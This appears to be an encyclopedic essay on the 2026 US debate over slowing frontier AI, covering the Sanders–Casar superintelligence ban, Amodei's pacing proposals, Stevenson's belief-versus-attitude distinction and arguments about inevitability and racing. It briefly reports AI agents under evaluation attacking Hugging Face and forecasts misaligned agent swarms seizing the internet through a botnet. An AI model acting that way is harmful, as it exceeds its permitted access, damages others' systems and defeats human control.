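# Disagreements of fact and of value in the public debate on the pace and direction of AI

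## What is disputed and the kinds of disagreement involved

In the public debate on the pace and direction of artificial intelligence (AI), legislators, company heads, researchers and commentators disagree about how fast the most capable AI systems should advance, what people should build them for, and who should decide. Some of their disagreements are empirical. These concern what is true, what will happen or what causes what, and evidence could in principle narrow them. Other disagreements concern values, such as what is desirable or fair and which trade-offs are acceptable, and these can persist when everyone accepts the same facts. Speakers rarely say which kind of disagreement they are having, and they often make both kinds of claim in one sentence.

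One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It would also temporarily halt work on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day. Under the House version, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, according to The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

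People oppose a law of this type for unrelated reasons, which a vote does not reveal. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, is against any moratorium because he thinks a global pause would be difficult to enforce and that “China’s not going to stop”, as MeriTalk reported in *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The Trump administration’s Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models. This objection is to the burden itself, so it would presumably stand even if every country accepted the same rules. A treaty with working inspections would largely answer Guthrie but do little to persuade someone who thinks the rules are undesirable. Proof that the rules imposed almost no burden would largely answer that person’s objection but not Guthrie’s.

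Often one person believes both that a pause is infeasible and that it is undesirable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls stopping or pausing AI development “both infeasible and undesirable”. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Only the first bears on feasibility, and only indirectly, by assuming that those states would carry on. The other two are reasons for not wanting a pause. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, “we would stop”. This identifies a crux, a question whose answer would change his conclusion.

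### Three questions that the debate mixes

The debate mixes three questions: whether anyone can influence the development of AI, how fast change will come, and what pace and direction are desirable.

The extreme position on influence is an inevitability claim, which holds that advanced AI will arrive, or will arrive at a certain time or in a certain form, whatever people choose. It often relies on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many statements that sound like inevitability claims are weaker. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. This is a claim about difficulty, and those treaties were achieved. Claims also differ in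 what they treat as beyond influence. Amodei thinks nobody can stop AI, but he says in the same essay that its risks “depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it”.

How fast change will come depends on how quickly frontier capabilities grow and on diffusion, the spread of a technology into firms, institutions and daily life. A major reason for expecting the frontier to speed up is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei distinguishes this full process, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, from the use of AI to help human developers, as Diario TI explains in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such help may already be substantial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified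 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) argues for the slower expectation by analogy with the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked on the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. On this view, extra intelligence only moves the delay to whichever physical or institutional step is slowest. The two expectations are compatible, because frontier models could improve very quickly while hospitals and factories change slowly.

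Questions about what is desirable concern both pace and direction. Pace is how fast AI advances. Direction is which kinds of AI people build, for which uses, and under whose control. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses both. Its temporary stop acts on pace, and its permanent ban acts on direction because it rules out one kind of AI at any speed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes nearly the same distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one of several years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral.

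The dispute over direction also includes who should control AI, since two parties can want the same slower pace and still disagree on who should set it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts this plan, which relies on an agreement among laboratories, with the law that Amodei wants.

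The dispute over pace alone involves two competing policies. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. A halt stops the development of more capable models, for a set time or until conditions are met. Sanders wants a halt. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, quotes him as saying when he introduced the bill that someone racing towards a cliff has to hit the brakes as well as ease off the gas pedal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants pacing, which he says “does not mean halting model training or technical progress”. The distinction is less clear than either of them suggests, because Amodei's later proposals would let regulators block the training of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, which for its developer would be a conditional halt.

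Neither policy has to stop diffusion. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, points out in an episode of its podcast that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. The pause in the House bill, however, would cover fine-tuning and modification, so users might keep an existing model while its developer could no longer adapt it.

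### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) drew a precise distinction between disagreements of fact and of value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when their desires, preferences or plans cannot all be satisfied. In both cases, at least one of them must also be unwilling to let the difference stand. One of his examples of disagreement in attitude is two friends who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other somewhere quiet. In another, a mother does not want her son John to play football because of the dangers, and John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

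John's case applies to AI almost unchanged, since two people can accept the same estimate of the chance of a catastrophe and disagree about whether to take the risk. The condition that somebody wants agreement also matters, because a law on frontier training binds both its supporters and its opponents, whereas people with opposed tastes in restaurants can eat separately.

Two people's beliefs and attitudes can each agree or conflict. If neither conflicts, there may be nothing to argue about. Two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works differ only in belief. If they agree on what two treatments would do but disagree about which disease should get the limited money, they differ in attitude. In Stevenson's example of a wage dispute, a union and a company differ in both, since they want different wages and also disagree about how much the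 cost of living has risen and what the company can afford.

Stevenson thought that moral disputes almost always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and that attitudes give these disputes their character. A summary of his essay “The Nature of Ethical Disagreement” from Oxford University Press gives two reasons. Attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant, and a dispute continues until the difference in attitude is resolved. For example, the date at which AI might begin to build its own successors matters a great deal to someone who fears a loss of human control, but less to someone who objects to a few companies owning the technology. Scientific methods can usually settle disagreements in belief, and this often helps to bring attitudes together, but the dispute may continue even when people agree on all the facts.

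Even on Stevenson's own account, the separation has limits because beliefs and attitudes affect each other. An executive with shares in an AI company, or a critic known for pessimism, may believe a claim because it suits them. Stevenson also tied the distinction to emotivism, the theory that moral language expresses attitudes instead of describing anything. But people who reject emotivism and think that moral claims are true or false can still use the distinction, since they can tell moral claims apart from claims about unemployment.

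### Five kinds of premise

People would check different kinds of belief in very different ways, and some disagreements are about words. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a study of podcast interviews on AI risk, therefore divides premises, the spoken or assumed statements on which a conclusion rests, into five kinds: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. Present facts, forecasts and causal claims are all beliefs in Stevenson's sense. Evaluations express what he would call attitudes, and definitions fit neither category well.

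The dispute over the Sanders–Casar bill is partly about definitions. As The Standard summarises it, the bill counts an AI as superintelligence if it outdoes people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could act in ways that would wipe out humanity or strip it of power. Dangerous abilities alone would therefore bring a system under the ban. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. People who agree on every model's test results could still disagree on whether the bill bans any existing system.

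In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei states that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. This is a claim about a present fact, and someone with access to the companies' records could check it. A forecast is the same sort of claim about a later time. In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Evidence can make this forecast more or less credible, but nobody can test it directly until those months have passed, and legislators who want to prevent such a takeover have to act before then.

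Most of the case in Amodei's second essay depends on the causal claim that developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small if they make the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he doubts that the same care will be enough for superintelligence, and he calls Anthropic's standard of good practice “woefully inadequate”.

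An evaluation ranks outcomes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. No measurement could show this ranking to be wrong, although whether a given system takes control away from people is a question of fact. Altman also wrote in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that society must soon choose how far beyond human intelligence it is willing to let AI go.

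Most conclusions about policy depend on several kinds of claim. Someone who argues that Congress should slow frontier training has to define which models count as frontier and claim that developers cannot yet monitor them well, that much more capable ones will arrive soon, that extra time would let researchers catch up, and that the added safety is worth delayed cures and slower growth. Opponents can reject the argument by rejecting any one of these points, which is a large part of why they are so varied.

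### Who ends up on the same side

In a hypothetical example, four people consider a law that would slow frontier training by two years. All four think the law is workable and would remove the risk of a catastrophe during those years. They disagree about how large that risk is without the law and how much risk they would accept to have the benefits of AI two years sooner.

| | Forecasts a 5% risk | Forecasts a 0.5% risk |
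|---|---|---|
| Would accept up to 1% | Adams: for the law | Clark: against |
| Would accept up to 10% | Baker: against | Davis: against |

Adams and Baker have the same forecast but take opposite sides on the law because their values differ. Adams also disagrees with Clark, who has the same values but a different forecast. Baker and Clark vote the same way even though they differ in both values and forecast. If a study convinced everyone that the risk was 5%, Clark would switch to Adams's side, while Baker and Davis would not change their positions. If it convinced everyone that the risk was 15%, all four would support the law, though their values would still differ as much as before. How much a difference in values matters to policy therefore depends partly on what the facts turn out to be.

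A fifth person, Evans, could share Adams's forecast and values and still vote against, because Evans thinks that China would carry on and that a slowdown at home would leave the danger in place. This position is close to Guthrie's and depends on a causal claim.

Real disagreements are harder to classify. Koçak and colleagues compare the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who resemble Adams and Clark. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio resemble Adams and Baker in that both expect AI to eliminate jobs but hold different values. However, they also disagree about causes, such as whether the labour market would correct itself without new policy.

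### The debate from March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, at a time when, in Amodei's later judgement, the idea of a pause made little sense.
- June 2025: Amodei criticised a plan for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as “far too blunt”, as Semafor reported in *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*.
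- 26 January 2026: Amodei published “The Adolescence of Technology”, an essay on AI's risks whose remedies interested Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, more than its warnings did.
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an incident that Amodei later gave as one of his two reasons for pacing.
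- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and Marcus came out against it the same day.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 23 and 24 September 2026: Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493, and Casar followed in the House with H.R. 10538, according to The Standard.
- Late September 2026: OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.
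- 29 September 2026: The heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which in Amodei's account advocates steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies.
- 8 October 2026: Guthrie and the Democratic Representative Ted Lieu said that slowing AI was not an option and backed a mandatory “kill switch” for dangerous systems, as MeriTalk reported.
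- 30 November 2026: Amodei called for legislation and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and hours later Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*.

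## The arguments that AI cannot or should not be slowed

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it is both infeasible and undesirable, as Amodei says of a full pause. NDTV's opinion article *The AI Revolution* makes both arguments. It expresses doubt that the world can realistically slow AI while the United States and China compete, and it says the risks justify serious safeguards but not necessarily a halt. The two claims are logically independent, since the first concerns what people can do and the second what they should do.

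### Arrival, timing and form

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that someone will eventually build it whatever anyone chooses, that no choice can change the date by much, or that it will end up taking a particular form, such as a replacement for workers rather than a tool for them. Each claim would defeat a different policy. The first would make a permanent ban on superintelligence futile, but slowing AI only requires that people can change the timing, and redirecting it only requires that they can change the form.

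The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that if people can create greater-than-human intelligence, somebody will, even if every government fears the result. His reason was that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument works well against a ban in one country but less well against a ban enforced by every major government, because competitors would then have to work in secret.

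Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, judging mainly by the trend in computer hardware. This forecast does not imply that the timing is inevitable, because a trend can be likely to continue even though people are free to stop it. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs. But he wrote that people have “the freedom to establish initial conditions”, and that they might reach superhuman intelligence by enhancing human minds with computers.

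In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a more cautious claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that people will obtain “all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology”, provided that “scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease”. A neglected capability, he reasons, gets easier to reach as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds.

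The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability were too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people never developed a technology within their reach even though research in general continued. If superintelligence is possible, a worldwide ban that prevented it forever would therefore refute the conjecture, but a ten-year halt would not. Bostrom gives no dates, and he allows that choices can change the order in which technologies arrive and that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

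The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, claim much more. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them “a false choice”. They expect AI to assist people in the short run, while its abilities are limited. In the long run, they argue, systems that fully replace workers will be far more competitive, so somebody will build them, and any nation that abstains will fall far behind. They argue more generally that humanity develops “roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order”, and cite the similar inventions of civilisations that had no contact with each other. Luke Drago reproduces much of this reasoning in *Technocalvinism* in order to rebut it.

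Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, though not forgo it. They describe their own choice as whether to speed up full automation or wait for others to start it.

| | Arrival | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Inevitable, if technically possible | Forecast for 2005–2030 | Competition favours less restricted designs, but people can influence the starting conditions |
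| Bostrom | Conjectured, if research continues | No claim | Order and use remain open |
| Barnett and colleagues | Inevitable | People can hasten or delay it | Inevitable: full replacement of human labour |

Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, objects that the Mechanize founders narrow their claim as they go, from technology in general to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. They use the narrower claim to explain why governments have restrained nuclear energy, which has substitutes, but not nuclear weapons. Drago calls the narrowed claim unfalsifiable, because a defender can always say that a technology people gave up was not decisive. This is a good objection to a general law of history, but it is weaker against the specific claim about AI, since economists can estimate what full automation would be worth before anyone builds it. Drago's other argument, which is more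 directly about the form AI takes, is that investors and researchers could make AI that augments workers competitive by backing it early, as governments did with renewable energy.

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that the determinist argument treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. Kulveit says a civilisation that became better at acting on shared intentions could choose which of the possible technologies to pursue. Whether people can coordinate well enough in time is a separate empirical question.

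### The case for not slowing down

The best-known statement that AI should go faster is “The Techno-Optimist Manifesto”, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen argues that growth raises living standards and that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder. His argument includes a forecast that AI will save many lives and a causal claim that slower development would delay cures. The comparison with murder is a contestable value judgment, since most people distinguish between killing someone and delaying the invention of a cure. A reader who rejects the comparison can still accept that the delay would do terrible harm.

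Andreessen's manifesto honours the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022. The best known of them is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos". He and his co-authors argued that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, that nobody can stop it, and that people should help it along. They said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. Their claims about physics and markets are empirical, but the instruction to help is a value judgment that does not follow from them, because someone could accept all of the movement's physics and still want human beings to survive the process.

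The argument from lost benefits does not require any of this philosophy. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that nobody should take a slowdown lightly, because advances in AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. But they also want the US government to start preparing now so that it has the option of pacing, in case automating AI research turns out to be as dangerous as many people in the industry fear.

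How much a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI depends on what is holding them back. If new cures depend on more capable models, a year's delay at the frontier could delay them by about a year. If they depend on clinical trials or on hospitals adopting existing systems, the delay could be much shorter. The loss also depends on the rate of progress used for comparison. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate “still much faster than even today's”. Under his proposal, cures would arrive later than with the full expected acceleration but sooner than at the current rate.

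People also disagree about what to weigh these benefits against. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes the view that the possible loss of all future generations outweighs almost any gain from speed. It argues that AI puts only the roughly eight billion people alive today at risk, so their possible deaths should be compared with the lives that AI could save and greatly improve. That comparison is fair only if whatever came after a catastrophe would be worth about as much as the human future it replaced. Much of the disagreement is about this value judgment, and better forecasts of AI capabilities would not resolve it.

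Other critics worry more about the power a slowdown would give regulators and the companies closest to them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire the rules that govern them to Amodei's call for pacing. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that laboratories can agree on limits. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, the head of Savvi AI, says a slowdown would let the laboratories earn more from their existing models and would invite regulation of the open-weight and Chinese models that undercut their prices.

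Some critics argue that rules to slow AI would favour incumbents, a causal claim that people can test against particular drafts. These critics also make a value judgement, that this would be worse than the risks the rules reduce. Their argument is mainly about who would control a slowdown, so they might accept one that gave the leading companies no say over the rules.

In September 2026, TIME published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* by Ravi Kumar (2026), who heads the IT services company Cognizant. According to the summary in Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), Kumar and two colleagues, Babak Hodjat and Jeff DeMarrais, oppose a coordinated pause because they think it would not make anyone safer. They expect the future of AI to lie in networks of specialised agents, not in one all-powerful system, and they want companies to start with tasks whose results they can measure and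 to build in controls before expanding. Almost all of this argument consists of forecasts and causal claims, so Kumar may value safety as much as Amodei does and disagree with him only about how to achieve it.

The main weakness of the TIME case is that controls on a customer's workflow do not apply to a model that is still in the laboratory. For example, no customer had deployed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Kumar also has a commercial interest in the adoption of AI. Rediff's *Cognizant CEO Warns Of AI Spending Trap* (2026) reports that he expects part of the frontier companies' future revenue to pass through firms like his. This interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it does not make them false.

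### How the positions come apart

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence, but he did not welcome it. He listed human extinction among the possible results and wrote that he would be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away. Kumar's argument does not depend on whether a pause is possible. If a pause would not make anyone safer, there is no reason to want one, even if it would be easy to arrange.

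Many people who want a slowdown accept a limited version of the claim that it cannot happen, which is that AI companies cannot slow down by themselves. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that they cannot because each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. She points out that in 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She concludes that voluntary restraint will not be enough, which is an argument for government action.

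It is difficult to hold the strongest forms of both claims, that AI cannot be slowed and that it should not be. Andreessen's argument that a slowdown would lose lives by delaying cures assumes that a slowdown is possible. Someone who wants to keep both claims has to weaken the first, for example by saying that a law would slow AI at home but not abroad. An interviewee quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) makes a similar argument, saying that competition will keep improving the models and that if the United States stops, “maybe China will go ahead”. A slowdown would then delay benefits such as cures without removing the danger.

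A person's attitude to speed does not determine their view of a slowdown. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing on the grounds that slower AI development is smoother, and smoother development is faster in the end. John Thornhill similarly warns in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a disaster could provoke public fury and excessive regulation. Conversely, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* discusses the objection that fast progress might be safer. Moving fast might make progress smoother, or use up advances that would otherwise come later, and safety research might be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive. A very cautious person who believed these causal claims would oppose slowing down now.

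### From “it will happen” to “we should build it”

Some people argue that because AI is coming regardless, they should help build it. This conclusion needs a further premise, since the inevitability of an event, such as a person's death, is not by itself a reason to hasten it.

If full automation will arrive whatever anyone does, refusing to build it cannot prevent its harms altogether, and people can choose only when it arrives or who builds it. To justify hastening it, Barnett and colleagues also need the premise that sooner is better. They argue only very briefly that full automation is desirable. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who largely shares their determinism, finds that they argue at length that technology determines social outcomes but offer only “a paragraph and a half of possibilities” on why the outcome will be good. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes their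 decision to found the company partly to beliefs he thinks are wrong, such as that human-level AI is relatively far off, and partly to their not minding outcomes that he minds very much. Even someone who welcomes full automation might prefer it later, if people would use the extra years to prepare.

"Better us than a rival" is a more persuasive argument. It has at least four premises: a rival will build the system anyway, whoever builds it first will have a lasting influence, "we" would build or use it better, and joining the race will not make it much more dangerous. Whether "we" would do better depends partly on competence and partly on whose values should prevail. The other three premises are straightforwardly empirical.

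Suppose a country expects its rival to build superintelligence with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and could build it itself with a 5% risk. Suppose also that only the first system finished matters. If the country joins the race with an even chance of winning and nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 7.5%. But if the competition makes both sides cut corners and doubles both risks, the overall risk rises to 15%, so the safer builder has made catastrophe more likely by joining.

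The premise about lasting influence is also open to doubt. Mint's *What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?* argues that a real race needs a definite finish line, a big reward for crossing it first, and no such reward for later finishers, and that AI meets none of these conditions. The usual reply is that recursive self-improvement would make a small lead unbeatable. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* answers that the leader might gain a month or two before others caught up or overtook it. This has been the pattern so far, but nobody has yet seen fully self-improving systems compete. The same article suggests that the heads of the top laboratories each believe that only they can handle the power well, a belief that can be true for at most one of them.

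The premise that somebody else will build it anyway is weakest when applied to individuals. Drago notes that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and had to add about half a billion more. If such people are so hard to replace, one who declines to work on full automation may delay it. Drago also argues that anyone who thought the outcome inevitable would not need to help bring it about. This does not answer the Mechanize founders, who can consistently believe that automation is certain and work to make it come sooner.

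A person who is sure that someone else would take their place may still have reason to refuse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and needs a job. A laboratory that develops such weapons offers him one, and if he declines, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams doubted that this was obvious, because a person has a special responsibility for his own actions as well as a responsibility for what happens.

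## The argument that AI development should be slowed

People who want AI development slowed argue that a small number of companies and governments decide how fast it advances, that safety research is falling behind, and that researchers would make good use of more time. These claims are empirical, but supporting a slowdown also requires a value judgment that the added safety is worth a longer wait for AI's benefits. Supporters broadly share this reasoning but propose very different policies, from a 60-day wait before a new model helps build the next one to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

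### Restraint as an ordinary choice

Katja Grace wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* for AI Impacts in December 2022. In her experience, people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down, and she thought they were applying a double standard. They would spend years on the enormously ambitious project of trying to design a safe superintelligence, but they gave up on slowing AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace asked them only to consider the idea seriously, and she guessed that some attempts to slow AI would probably be worthwhile.

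As evidence that people can slow AI development, Grace notes that they already hold back many valuable technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in very different countries barely pursue human cloning, even without an explicit international agreement. These examples show that a technology's value does not guarantee quick development. The vaccine ban also supports her opponents' case, because it suggests how many people can die because of caution.

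A common reply is that whoever slows down will lose a race. Grace answers with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a technology. A player who builds loses 1 unit, but a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does, which is the usual picture of an arms race. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe. A player who expects the other to build should still build, since that reduces the average loss from 10 units to 6, but a player who expects the other to hold back should also hold back, because building alone now loses 1 unit on average.

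With these payoffs, a player should always build if the risk of catastrophe is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and do what the other player does if it is in between. Grace stresses that she made the payoffs up, and in them extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. Two governments with the same forecast could therefore disagree about whether to race if they rank the outcomes differently.

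The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a more direct argument in his Guardian essay “Human-level AI is not inevitable”. He quotes Altman's 2019 remark that “technology happens because it is possible” and replies that technology results from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. He asks whether anyone should try to build a technology that the heads of the leading laboratories believe could cause human extinction. Altman's call in November 2026 for society to choose a limit fits Lovely's view better than it fits Altman's 2019 remark.

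### What the time would be for

Grace thinks that even a year or two of delay would be worth a lot. A year's delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and people would have to use only a tiny fraction of them well for the delay to be worthwhile. Relations between countries might improve in that time, and public opinion might change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

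The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules requiring systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". By May 2023, 27,565 people had signed the letter, including Marcus and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that it did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

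The signatories also wrote that decisions such as whether to automate all jobs “must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders”. This is a value judgement about who should decide, and it would still apply if the companies' forecasts turned out to be right.

Amodei objects that nobody could have done much with the extra time in 2023. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so using them to study the risks of later AI was, he says, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. This is an empirical disagreement about when safety research becomes productive. A signatory could reply that the letter also called for regulators and auditors, which take years to set up however weak the models are.

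By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. One reason was that he believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. He links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter that employees of AI companies published in July. His own plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek whatever agreement they could get with authoritarian ones.

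An Anthropic co-founder believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, align models with human values, study what happens inside them, and test them for longer. Much of his case depends on this forecast, because a year or two would help far less if making superintelligence safe would take ten years of research, or if researchers can only learn how to do it from much more capable models.

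### Amodei's five principles and the waiting period

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) give the details:

1. Risk assessment: developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
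2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models for risks such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators: outside experts would have the same kind of access to each company as its employees.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
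5. Pacing: regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that individual states could exceed. Companies that followed them would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The proposal comes at a favourable time because Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

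The waiting period would begin when a company finished training a model that advanced the frontier. Until it ended, the company could not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. People would have time to study the model before the company used it to build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, he wants some delay to stop the process from “accelerating out of control”.

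A fixed wait before each new model would matter more as progress sped up. Suppose that a model needs 180 days to build its successor, the successor needs 90 days to build the next model, and the time keeps halving. The fourth new model would arrive after about 11 months, and later ones would follow within days of each other. With a 90-day wait before each step, the fourth would arrive after about 23 months, and every later step would take at least 90 days. The same wait would make less difference today because people still do much of the research and a new model takes months to develop.

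The real effect would probably be smaller than in this example, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Someone would also have to decide which research counts as safety work. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company decides this itself, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, points out. Embedded evaluators could check how it decides, which is one reason the fourth principle depends on the third.

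### OpenAI's limits and the accelerationist case

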